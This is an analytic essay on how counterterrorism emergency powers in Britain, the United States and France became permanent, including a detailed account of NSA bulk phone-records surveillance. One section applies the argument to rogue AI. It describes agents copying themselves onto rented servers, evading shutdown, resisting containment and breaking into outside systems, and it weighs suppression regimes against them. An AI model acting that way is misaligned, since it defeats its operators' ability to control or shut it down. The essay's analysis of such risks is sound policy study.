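# Surveillance and civil-liberties costs of permanent threat-management regimes

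## What a permanent threat-management regime is

A threat-management regime is a set of laws, agencies and surveillance meant to hold a threat at a tolerable level. It is permanent when nobody responsible for it expects the threat to end. The best-documented example is open-ended counterterrorism. Since the 1970s, several democracies have responded to political violence with exceptional powers to exclude, detain, search and intercept, and some of those powers have lasted for decades. Their civil-liberties costs are the resulting losses of privacy, free movement, free speech and fair trial, including for people who never posed any threat. In 2025 and 2026, artificial intelligence researchers described a similar danger, in which AI systems escape their operators' control and survive as copies on scattered machines, and no one could be sure of having removed the last copy.

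### Ending, preventing and managing a threat

A government that tries to end a threat can stop once the threat is gone. When the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, the campaign against the disease was complete, and countries stopped vaccinating the general public. A war fought for the enemy's surrender also has a defined end.

Prevention deals with a threat that has not yet arisen. The licensing rules for nuclear power stations, for example, have no end date, and nobody expects one. But legislatures usually pass such rules as ordinary law, and they regulate an activity rather than suspects. Nobody defends them as a response to an exceptional danger that will pass.

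Threat management means accepting that an existing threat will continue and trying to keep its harm within a level that society can live with. Butcher names this aim in the title of *An Acceptable Level of Violence*, his study of British security policy in Northern Ireland from 1969 to 1979. Governments seldom state it so plainly. On 28 November 1974 the British Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, asked the House of Commons for new powers against terrorism. He spoke of measures "to combat and to overcome terrorism", and added that while a political solution eluded the government, only "skilled and patient police work" could achieve this (Hansard, 1974). The declared aim was to end the violence, but in practice the government would manage it until a settlement that nobody could date. Whether anyone has written down what success would look like is therefore a better guide to a regime's type than what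 ministers declare.

Governments usually justify an exceptional power on the condition that it lasts only as long as the danger, which implies a promise to stop using it. When the policy is to manage the danger rather than eliminate it, no official has the task of declaring it over, and no event would count as its end. At every review the danger still exists, so the justification still applies.

Evidence about the threat does not easily break this loop. An attack shows that the danger is real, while a quiet year may mean either that the danger has faded or that the powers worked. A minister who lets the powers lapse will be blamed if they were preventing attacks.

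A managed threat has no built-in end date, so somebody has to set one for the powers used against it. A long-lived power is not necessarily bad, since a threat can last thirty years and warrant a response throughout. Such a power can also still end, because legislatures can repeal it if it costs too much or achieves too little, and courts can strike it down.

One obvious remedy is to tie the power to the severity of the danger, not merely to its existence. International human rights law already does this. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the United Nations expert on human rights in counterterrorism, explains in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018) that a state may suspend some of its treaty obligations only in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only by exceptional and temporary measures. She cites the four conditions that the European Commission of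 Human Rights drew up in 1969. The danger must be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation, and threaten the organised life of the community, and the normal restrictions that the law allows must be plainly inadequate.

A threat at a tolerable level can hardly pass that test, because violence that threatens the organised life of the nation is not tolerable. Without such a threat, the legal emergency is over. States have found two ways around this. They can routinely extend the emergency, which Ní Aoláin counts as a permanent emergency once it has gone on for years. Or they can move the powers into ordinary law, where no proclamation is necessary, which she identifies as the problem that human rights protection has met in practice. A managed threat also lacks the clear limits that help bring emergency powers to an end. Ní Aoláin writes that these powers are least likely to persist when the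 legislature tailors them to a specific, defined crisis, because everyone can then see when the crisis is over.

### The basic terms

An *emergency power* is an authority that a legislature grants because of an exceptional danger and would not accept in ordinary law. The powers Jenkins sought in 1974 are a good example, partly because he had not wanted them at first. In July he told a member of Parliament that he did not think additional powers would be helpful (Hansard, 26 July 1974). Bombs exploded in Birmingham on 21 November, and the next day he blamed an intensifying campaign by the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and said he was urgently considering emergency legislation (Hansard, 22 November 1974). Three days later he conceded that the powers he now sought were "Draconian" and proposed to review them within six months (Hansard, 25 November 1974). The resulting bill allowed the government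 to ban organisations and to exclude people from Great Britain or the whole United Kingdom (Hansard, 27 November 1974).

A *standing power* is an authority that is available all the time, without a new declaration of emergency. In September 2001 the United States Congress authorised the president to use armed force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September, and set no expiry date. According to Ní Aoláin's report, such authorisations construct a state of war "all the time" but also "everywhere". An emergency power can become a standing one without any change in its wording, because the emergency recedes and the authority stays.

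A *sunset clause* is a provision that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. A House of Commons rule dating from 1811 requires every temporary law to state its precise duration in a distinct clause. University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018) explains how renewal usually works in British anti-terrorism law. A minister lays an order before Parliament. Under the stricter of two procedures, the powers lapse unless both Houses debate and approve the order. Under the weaker procedure, the order takes effect automatically unless one House objects. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws* (2016) describes a power over terrorist suspects that was due to expire on 13 December 2016, five years after its enactment. The article, written a month before that date, described expiry as unlikely.

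A managed threat has no end date of its own, so a sunset clause imposes one by law. However, legislators voting on renewal tend to ask again whether the danger persists, and they usually conclude that it does. In *Do sunset clauses work?*, Blackbourn (2016) found that such clauses in British and Australian anti-terrorism laws had rarely ended the measures. She argues that parliaments include them instead for accountability, because they oblige a parliament that legislated in haste to review what it passed.

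*Function creep* is the use of a power for purposes, or against people, other than those for which the legislature granted it. The term comes from the study of technology. Koops's *The Concept of Function Creep* starts from the plain sense of a system expanding "beyond its original purposes". The version published in the journal Law, Innovation and Technology (2021) formally defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's ...". The change is imperceptible because each extension looks like a small step in the same direction, but together the steps produce a different kind of system without the debate that a new system would have provoked. As an example from outside data processing, Ní Aoláin describes how some countries set up special criminal courts only for terrorist suspects, then extended them to other crimes and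 to criminal gangs.

*Entrenchment* is the process by which a power becomes hard to remove, whatever happens to the threat that justified it. Britain's temporary law of 1974 was due to lapse in November 1975. Hansard for 28 October 1975 shows that Jenkins had concluded the powers should continue, and in Hansard's *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Bill* debate he asked the House "with regret" to pass a second temporary law. Members did not prepare to debate the renewal order "for the last time" until March 2000, according to Hansard (2000), and by then a permanent law was on its way to replace it. Duration alone does not prove entrenchment, since the IRA's campaign continued through most of those years, so the period after the threat fell is more revealing.

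The *ratchet thesis* is the broader claim that state power grows in each crisis and does not return to its earlier level afterwards. Entrenchment concerns one power at a time, so a single law can become entrenched even if the ratchet thesis is false.

### The three countries

Most of the evidence comes from three countries. Britain legislated in 1974 against violence arising from the conflict in Northern Ireland. It is the most useful of the three for questions of timing, because the peace agreement of 1998 came close to ending the original threat. The United States declared a "global war on terror" in 2001; later administrations largely dropped the phrase, but many of the practices built on it continued. American measures included *bulk collection*, gathering data about a whole population or network first and searching it for suspects later. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance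 Act has also let agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants since 2008. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and lifted it two years later, after writing versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law, so one can see which powers outlasted the emergency.

### Why the question arises for AI

*Rogue AI* means an AI system that operates outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to control it. For example, a company might retire an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, after the agent has already copied itself to rented servers elsewhere, where the copies keep working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a larger version, which it calls "rogue replication": a self-sustaining population of agents that obtains its own computing resources, evades shutdown and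 outlives its original task, while no party has the authority to shut it down everywhere. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that copies become harder to control when they spread beyond the developer's own infrastructure.

Ending such a threat would require proof that no copy remained, which may be impossible to get. Barnett (2026) explains the technical reasons in *The Closing Window*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours halting the development of the most advanced AI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a single cluster of only a few chips can then run it. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, take up about one terabyte for the top openly available systems and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Training also spreads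 copies across many chips and saves many more along the way, so a developer who deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival state. Barnett concludes that creating a catastrophically dangerous model should be enough to trigger monitoring of the developer's computing and "continued surveillance" for leaks. He warns that the model may already have leaked by the time surveillance begins.

Barnett prefers prevention, a ban on training such models, because containment would extend monitoring to even small clusters. His version of prevention would still track chip production, gather all but the smaller clusters into monitored data centres and restrict some research. Both approaches therefore require standing powers, though by his account prevention requires a smaller set.

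A plan for responding to an AI escape shows how ending a threat can turn into managing it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from threat neutralisation, which eliminates it. The system's survival is "permissible" during containment, but authorities must neutralise it before they lift the restrictions, or they will be back where they started. If the system actively resists, each measure stays in force until verification is complete.

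On paper, then, the restrictions have an end condition. But if Barnett is right that nobody can verify deletion, that condition may never be met, and a plan for ending the threat becomes a regime for managing it without anyone having chosen that. Gruetzemacher writes that the one sure method is to leave some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely, though he thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage had approached an existential scale. He is thinking of measures as drastic as disconnecting networks, which people would be impatient to restore. People would be less impatient to lift measures they notice less, such as monitoring. He also describes a less dramatic danger, a swarm of modestly capable agents that would be hard to eradicate because they are spread across cloud servers and consumer devices and keep copying themselves.

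*Suppression* is the continuous finding and removal of rogue AI copies when nobody expects to eradicate them. It would operate on *compute*, the chips, servers and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. Almost all of that equipment would belong to people and firms with no connection to any rogue system, so suppression would affect civil liberties as well as computer security.

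No state runs a suppression regime today, and it is uncertain whether one will ever be necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI systems had shown an ability to resist shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. Models at the time could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. The report predates the mid-2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, so it is a poor guide to the limits of what agents can do now.

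The regime as a whole is hypothetical, but preparation has begun. *Infinite Potential*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which RAND convened a simulated National Security Council committee to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Some of the powers that suppression would need already appear in draft laws now before legislators.

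### Two questions for every case

Judging whether a power has outlasted its reason requires knowing why ministers asked for it and what happened to it when that reason weakened. How long the power has been law shows little, because a government managing a threat can nearly always say that some danger remains. A change in the reasons given for the power is better evidence. If ministers introduced a power to stop bombings and its defenders later cite drug gangs, the original reason was no longer enough to justify keeping it.

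Some of the harm the power did to people who posed no threat can be counted, such as how many people the authorities stopped, searched, detained or excluded but never charged. Other harm leaves no record. A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they think they may be watched, so measuring it means measuring what people did not do. The harm also falls unevenly. Ní Aoláin reports that counterterrorism laws that apply to everyone on paper are in practice aimed at particular groups and minorities, and that permanent laws make the resulting discrimination permanent too.

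She also cites several decades of data that link long emergencies with serious and sustained human rights violations. That link is a correlation, and countries with the worst conflicts are likely to have both the longest emergencies and the most abuses. Records from a single country give firmer evidence when they show how many people a given power affected and how many of them had any part in the threat.

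## How emergency powers pass into ordinary law

Emergency powers usually become permanent in four steps. A government declares an emergency, or a legislature passes a temporary law. The government or legislature then renews it, at first after real debate and later as routine. The legislature copies some of the powers into a statute with no end date. Finally, the government lifts the emergency or repeals the temporary law, and the copied powers stay in force. Britain took 26 years to complete all four steps. France lifted its emergency after two years and made the copied powers permanent less than four years later. The United States has mostly stopped at the second step, because a president can renew an emergency indefinitely and has little need for a permanent statute.

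### The United States: a renewal every September

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from continuing unnoticed. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) traces the law to a Senate committee that set out in the early 1970s to study the effects of ending the only emergency then known to be in force. President Truman had declared it in 1950 over "communist imperialism". The committee discovered three others, concerning a banking crisis, a postal strike and foreign trade.

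The Act ended those four emergencies and set terms for new ones. A president must formally declare an emergency and specify which statutory powers he is activating, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice. Every six months, each chamber of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it.

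Congress has rarely carried out the six-month reviews required by the National Emergencies Act. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held two in 1980, for the emergency over Iran, under Frank Church, who had also led the committee whose work produced the Act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting until a member of the House introduced a resolution to end an emergency in 2005. Congress now treats the six-month rule as allowing a vote rather than requiring one. Annual renewal requires only the president's signature.

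President George W. Bush declared an emergency on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It allowed him to call reservists to active duty and to lift some limits on the size and staffing of the armed forces. Every president since has renewed it. The only justification in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025) is that "the terrorist threat continues". President Trump gave the same reason for the twenty-fifth renewal in September 2026, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*.

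The use of these powers has shifted, although the stated reason for them is the same. In October 2017 Trump amended one of the 2001 orders so that the military could recall more retired personnel, which the Pentagon said would help with a shortage of Air Force pilots. That same year Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, argued that emergency powers exist to cover the time until Congress can act, and that Congress had already had 16 years to do so.

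A second emergency, which Bush declared on 23 September 2001, matters more for civil liberties because it lets the government freeze the property of people and groups it designates as terrorists or their supporters, without first convicting them of anything. Trump renewed it in September 2025 (American Presidency Project, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Persons Who Commit*, 2025). Truthout quotes Julie Myers Wood, who worked on these sanctions at the Treasury under Bush: "No one decided the framework should be permanent and designed it accordingly." By her account, officials kept renewing it because they could not contemplate letting it lapse and did not want to reopen it.

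But most emergencies under the Act have ended. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Presidents later revoked or let expire 23 of the 32 made before 14 September 2001. At least five of the 23 ended only because a new declaration replaced them. Others, such as those over South Africa, Haiti and Sierra Leone, ended when the underlying disputes did.

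Sanctions against a particular government can end when that government falls or changes its policy. The emergencies over terrorism, drug trafficking and weapons proliferation have no comparable event to end them. Some disputes between states also last for a long time. The oldest emergency on the list dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, and the latest notice extending it, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), says that relations "have not yet normalized".

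### How *Chadha* changed the votes needed

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which required a simple majority in each chamber and gave the president no role. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in immigration law that let one chamber overturn a decision not to deport someone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. Because a concurrent resolution is not presented to the president, the ruling also undermined the procedure for ending emergencies.

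In 1985, Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency. The president can veto that resolution, so a president who has declared an emergency can keep it in force unless two-thirds of those voting in each chamber override the veto.

Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, thought little would change in practice. He argued that if both chambers wanted to end an emergency and the president disagreed, the two branches would be at an impasse under the old procedure or the new one. But the amendment changed which branch prevails in that impasse, from Congress to the president.

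In February 2019, Trump declared an emergency at the southern border after Congress refused him the money he wanted for a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's attempt to override him got 248 votes when it needed 286. Both chambers passed a second resolution in September. He vetoed that too, and the Senate fell seven votes short of an override. Under the 1976 rules, either resolution would have ended the emergency without his signature.

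In *Congressional Oversight, the Executive, and the Legacy of INS v. Chadha*, the American watchdog group POGO blames the ruling for leaving Congress little ability to check emergency powers, but the ruling is only part of the explanation. In July 2023 the House voted on ending five old sanctions emergencies, and the first three resolutions each won 30 votes or fewer. House majorities have also suspended the Act's fast-track procedure when it might have forced an awkward vote. None of the 13 resolutions on which Congress had taken some action by February 2025 concerned the emergency of 14 September 2001, and the *Chadha* ruling cannot explain why Congress never voted on ending it.

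Only one of these resolutions had become law by then. In 2023 Congress voted to end the COVID-19 emergency, and President Biden signed the resolution.

### A war authorisation with no renewal date

The Authorization for Use of Military Force of September 2001 was a standing power from the start. The Senate passed it by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. It allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the 11 September attacks, or harboured those who did. It has no end date, requires no annual notice and sets no geographical limit.

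In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court accepted that the authorisation also allowed the military to detain enemy fighters captured in Afghanistan for as long as the conflict there lasted. After American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021, the government continued to hold prisoners at Guantánamo Bay under the same law.

President Obama said in 2013 that he wanted to refine and ultimately repeal the 2001 authorisation for the use of military force. A year later his administration relied on it to fight Islamic State, a group that did not exist under that name in 2001. In March 2023 the Senate voted 86 to 9 against repealing it.

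An annual renewal at least requires someone to restate the reason for a power, however briefly. This authorisation has no such requirement, and the executive can keep using it until a majority in Congress is willing to revoke it, probably over a veto.

### Britain: from the 1974 Act to the Terrorism Act 2000

The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 allowed British police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and also provided for bans on organisations and exclusion orders. Ministers had to win a vote in Parliament every six months to keep these powers. Parliament replaced the act with new ones in 1976, 1984 and 1989, all with "Temporary Provisions" in the title, and moved to yearly renewal.

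The controls weakened slightly. The 1984 Act would have expired after five years even if Parliament had renewed it every year, so the government had to bring in a new bill. The *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1989* (1989) had no five-year limit. Parliament continued it for 12 months from 22 March 1990 and again every year after that. The eleventh and last renewal under the 1989 Act, the *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1989 (Continuance) Order 2000* (2000), took effect on 22 March 2000. The permanent law replaced the 1989 Act on 19 February 2001, about a month before that renewal would have run out.

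By then the original danger was much smaller. The main Irish republican and loyalist groups were on ceasefire, and the parties in Northern Ireland had signed a peace agreement in April 1998. But a splinter group killed 29 people with a bomb at Omagh that August, and Parliament passed further anti-terrorism measures within weeks.

A government inquiry under Lord Lloyd of Berwick, a senior judge, had already considered what powers Britain would need if peace in Northern Ireland lasted, and in 1996 it recommended a permanent law to replace the temporary ones. The Terrorism Act 2000 followed that advice and replaced annual renewal of its main provisions with an annual report to Parliament. It also covered terrorism of every kind, including violence over purely domestic causes, whereas the older laws had applied only to terrorism connected with Northern Ireland and, for some powers, to international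 terrorism.

The reason for the powers had therefore changed, which is a sign of entrenchment. Statewatch's *UK* (2000), a critical account by a civil-liberties group, points out that Labour had spent years in opposition voting against renewal of the temporary law before producing one that was permanent and broader. Ministers did have a case, since al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, and suicide bombers later killed 52 people in London in 2005. In 2000 it was hard to tell whether the new reason was a pretext or a correct reading of a new danger.

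The permanent law kept the power to ban organisations, the related offences of membership and fundraising, special powers of arrest and search, the questioning of travellers at ports, and detention for up to seven days. It left out exclusion orders, which had allowed a minister to bar a British citizen from part of the country without a trial, a power ministers had already let lapse in 1998. It also transferred the power to approve detention beyond 48 hours from the Home Secretary to judges. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled against the old arrangement in 1988, and Britain had responded by suspending the relevant treaty obligation, arguing that it faced an emergency. The transfer to judges allowed the government to withdraw that suspension.

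Northern Ireland kept a separate set of temporary powers, which needed annual renewal and had a five-year limit. Parliament extended them once and let most of them end in 2007. The power to hold some trials there without a jury survived in a new law, and Parliament has renewed it every two years since.

### France: emergency measures rewritten as ordinary ones

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. Under that law, a state of emergency lasts 12 days unless parliament extends it. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6, and parliament extended the emergency six times in all.

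On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for a fourth time, by six months. Parliament took the attack as a reason to keep the emergency powers, though it could have counted as evidence that they did not work, since it happened while they were in force.

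In 2017, President Macron's government presented a new law as the way to end the state of emergency. Parliament passed the law on internal security and the fight against terrorism (SILT, from its French initials) in October, and it took effect as the emergency expired on 1 November. The law kept narrower versions of the four main emergency measures and let the authorities use them only to prevent terrorism.

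| Measure | During the emergency | Under the SILT law |
|---|---|---|
| Home searches | A prefect, the state's local representative, could order one without a judge's approval | A judge in Paris must approve the search in advance |
| Restrictions on a suspect's movement | Confinement at home for up to 12 hours a day, and reporting to police up to three times a day | The suspect must stay within an area at least as large as a municipality and report at most once a day, for no more than 12 months in total |
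| Closing premises | Places of worship, bars, theatres and meeting halls | Places of worship only, for up to six months |
| Security zones | Broad control over movement and residence in an area | Searches at the entrance to a protected site or event |

The interior minister can still restrict the movements of someone whom no court has convicted or charged, on the basis of intelligence reports that the person may find hard to challenge. There must be serious reasons to think that the person's behaviour poses a particularly serious threat, and the person must also have terrorist contacts or support terrorist ideas. Before 2015, French authorities could impose comparable restrictions in ordinary times mainly through a criminal investigation under a judge.

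Parliament gave the four measures an end date of 31 December 2020. It extended them by seven months, partly because the pandemic had disrupted its timetable, then made them permanent in a law of 30 July 2021. That law would also have let the minister restrict some released terrorist prisoners for up to two years, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, struck down that provision and kept the 12-month limit.

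The 1955 law also remains in force, and the government used it again in New Caledonia during the riots of May 2024. France therefore has permanent counterterrorism powers in ordinary law and a full set of emergency powers in reserve. When Britain and France moved their powers into ordinary law, both narrowed them and gave judges a larger role, but the powers no longer had an end date.

### The ratchet thesis and its critics

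Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, gave the ratchet thesis its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He divided the effect of a crisis on government into five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. Higgs accepted that governments shed powers after a crisis, but he argued that the retrenchment is incomplete, so government ends up larger than it would have been without the crisis.

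Higgs based his argument on American history, above all the two world wars and the Depression. Crises leave behind agencies, legal precedents and interest groups that benefit from the new arrangements. More important, in his view, crises change what people believe government may properly do. Measures that once seemed outrageous become familiar, and officials use them sooner in the next crisis.

In *Chaos and Rules*, published in the Yale Law Journal in 2003, the law professor Oren Gross argued that the line between emergencies and normal times, which constitutional lawyers tend to assume is clear, disappears in practice as governments extend emergencies and courts adapt ordinary doctrine to accommodate them. Governments then start each new crisis with the powers they kept from the last one.

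Under his remedy, an official who believes that only an illegal act can avert a disaster should break the law openly, then ask the public to approve the act or punish it. The law would stay unchanged, and the act would set no precedent. But a frightened public may approve almost anything, particularly when the act falls on an unpopular minority.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected the thesis that emergency powers expand but never contract. They asked what mechanism would cause this, and argued that a legislature that grants a power out of fear can repeal it once the fear subsides. They added that interest groups form on both sides, and that people who get used to a power can also get used to living without it.

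Posner and Vermeule also pointed to wartime measures that did not become permanent features of American law. President Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention during the Civil War, and the government prosecuted critics of the First World War and interned Japanese Americans during the Second. Americans today have far stronger protection for political speech than they had in 1917. When a power does survive, Posner and Vermeule argued, it may be because it proved useful and the legislature learned from the emergency.

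The National Emergencies Act provides one mechanism by which emergency powers persist. Since 1985 a president has needed only a signature to continue an emergency, while Congress may need two-thirds of both chambers to end it. But this cannot be the general explanation, because British law put the burden on ministers, who had to win a vote in both Houses every year to keep their powers, and they won every time. In both systems, a politician risks far more blame by ending a power just before an attack than by keeping one that was unnecessary.

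Most of Posner and Vermeule's examples also come from wars that ended. A managed threat has no such end, so the return to normal after 1865 or 1945 is weak evidence about what will happen after 2001.

### Powers that legislatures took back

Legislatures sometimes reduce security powers without a victory to prompt them. One example is the limit on detention without charge in British terrorism cases. The limit was seven days in the 1974 Act and again in 2000. Parliament raised it to 14 days in 2003, and the government asked for 90 after the London bombings of 2005. The House of Commons rejected 90 days by 322 votes to 291 and approved 28 instead. A proposal for 42 days failed in the House of Lords in 2008.

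The 28-day limit needed annual renewal. The coalition government that took office in 2010 let it lapse in January 2011, which returned the limit to 14 days, and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 made that limit permanent. The police had not held anyone for longer than 14 days since 2007, so ministers could say that the change made little practical difference, but they kept draft legislation ready to restore 28 days in a crisis.

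In a comparable American case, Congress authorised force against Iraq in 1991 and again in 2002. The second law's main target, Saddam Hussein's government, fell in 2003, but the law remained in force, and the Trump administration cited it in 2020 to justify killing an Iranian general in Baghdad. The Senate voted to repeal both authorisations in March 2023, though in the same debate it refused to repeal the 2001 authorisation. The House did not act on that bill, and Congress did not repeal the two Iraq authorisations until the annual defence act that Trump signed in December 2025.

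These cases refute the simplest version of the ratchet thesis, in which powers never shrink. They are weaker evidence against Higgs's version. The fourteen-day limit is half the peak but still twice the limit that ministers called draconian in 1974. The Iraq authorisations ended completely, but only 22 years after the fall of the government they targeted.

Legislatures gave up powers that had fallen out of use or lost most of their purpose. Exclusion orders had lost most of their purpose by 1998, the police had stopped using the longest detentions, and the original enemy in Iraq was gone. Legislators kept the powers that officials were still using, such as the 2001 authorisation and the French restrictions on movement. Posner and Vermeule would expect this because a sensible legislature keeps what works, and Gross would expect it because people stop noticing a power that officials use all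 the time.

Separating these explanations requires a power that officials still used after its threat had largely gone. The closest case is Northern Ireland between 1998 and 2000, when Parliament kept most of the powers and adopted a broader justification for them. One case is not enough to decide between the explanations, especially since attacks in the following years gave the broader justification some support. Higgs's claim is even harder to test because it requires comparing current law with what the law would have been without the crisis. The British, French and American cases are well known because their powers lasted, so they cannot show how often emergency powers last in general.

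## How bulk surveillance works and what it has found

Posner and Vermeule's argument that legislatures keep the powers that work depends on someone being able to tell which ones do. This is hard with surveillance because the agencies that run it hold nearly all the evidence of its results and keep most of it secret. Two American programmes are better documented than most. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish classified documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. Within about a year an official watchdog with access to the secret files had examined both programmes. It advised the government to end the programme that collected Americans' telephone records, and found the other, which collects foreigners' messages under Section 702, valuable.

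### What the phone-records programme collected

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The FBI had to apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. From May 2006 the court allowed the NSA to use this section to collect nearly all the calling records of certain telephone companies. By then the NSA had been collecting such records for more than four years on the president's authority alone.

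The fullest public account of the programme is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The Board is an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism measures for their effect on civil liberties. According to the report, the government applied for a new order about every 90 days, and the companies then sent the NSA each day's new records. Each record gave the two telephone numbers and the call's date, time and length. The records did not include names or anything the callers said, and the companies removed mobile-phone location data before sending the records. Most of the calls were between two people in the United States.

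Omitting names from phone records offers little protection, since the government can find a number's owner in a directory or by subpoena. The NSA kept the records for five years, while regulations required phone companies to keep theirs for only 18 months.

Analysts had to begin each search with a particular telephone number or similar identifier, known as the seed. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organisation named in the court's order. If the seed belonged to an American, the suspicion could rest partly, but not solely, on activity that the First Amendment protects, such as worship or political speech.

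The search returned every number that had been in contact with the seed, which analysts called the first hop. They could then look at the contacts of those numbers, and at the contacts of those contacts, up to a third hop. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explains the reasoning with a hypothetical suspect, A, who sometimes calls an unknown number, B. Nothing about the calls looks unusual, so an investigator with only A's records would have no reason to pursue B. But B's records might show contact with C, a number already of interest to the agency, which would give the investigator a reason to pursue B.

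### From one number to 420,000

If every number has *k* contacts and none overlap, the *h*th hop reaches *k* to the power *h* numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated that, with 75 contacts each, the first hop reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third 421,875. One official's suspicion about a single number could therefore expose the records of more than 420,000 others.

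The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Because the number of contacts is cubed, halving it cuts the reach to an eighth, about 53,000. People who know each other also tend to share contacts, so the true figure would be lower than the formula gives. But a busy switchboard can link thousands of strangers in one hop, which is one reason NSA technicians could remove "high volume" numbers before analysts saw the data.

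In late 2012 the court approved an automated version. It periodically ran every approved seed and copied all the records within three hops into a separate collection, the "corporate store". Analysts could search this store without suspecting the person they looked up, and could combine it with other data. The court's orders did not require a record of what they did there. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, which by the Board's arithmetic would put more than 120 million numbers in the store. This figure is illustrative and does not allow for overlap, but it shows how limited the main safeguard was, since the suspicion test did not protect anyone in the chain beyond the owner of the seed.

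President Obama cut the limit to two hops in January 2014, without changing what the NSA collected. By the same arithmetic, each seed would then reach 5,625 numbers instead of 421,875, almost 99 per cent fewer.

### The claim of 54 plots

Officials defended the two leaked programmes together, often citing one figure. In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, credited them with helping to disrupt terrorist plots and activities in 54 cases. The underlying list was looser, covering 54 events in which either programme had "contributed to a success story". At a Senate hearing that October, Alexander agreed that not all of the 54 were plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States.

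Twelve of the 54 involved the telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the classified files on all twelve and sorted the cases by what the records had contributed. Some cases fall into more than one category.

| What the telephone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
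| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
| Directly contributed to disrupting a plot | 0 |

The case officials cited most often was a plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. That September the NSA intercepted urgent emails about explosives from an unknown person in the United States to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. He abandoned the plan when he realised the authorities were watching him. The telephone records supplied a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the man, and police did not arrest him until January 2010. The Board found no sign that the database's speed or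 its five years of stored records had made a difference.

The one arguable discovery was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his number and a Somali number it was tracking because of its association with al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group. The FBI, which had investigated Moalin some years earlier and closed the case for lack of information, reopened it. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of funding the group. Prosecutors did not accuse any of them of planning an attack. The Board doubted that even this case needed bulk collection, because the NSA already had the Somali number and Moalin's number had also come up in other FBI investigations. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the collection had broken surveillance law, but it upheld the convictions because it found that the telephone records had not tainted the trial evidence. It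 added that any contrary impression left by officials' public statements was inconsistent with the classified record.

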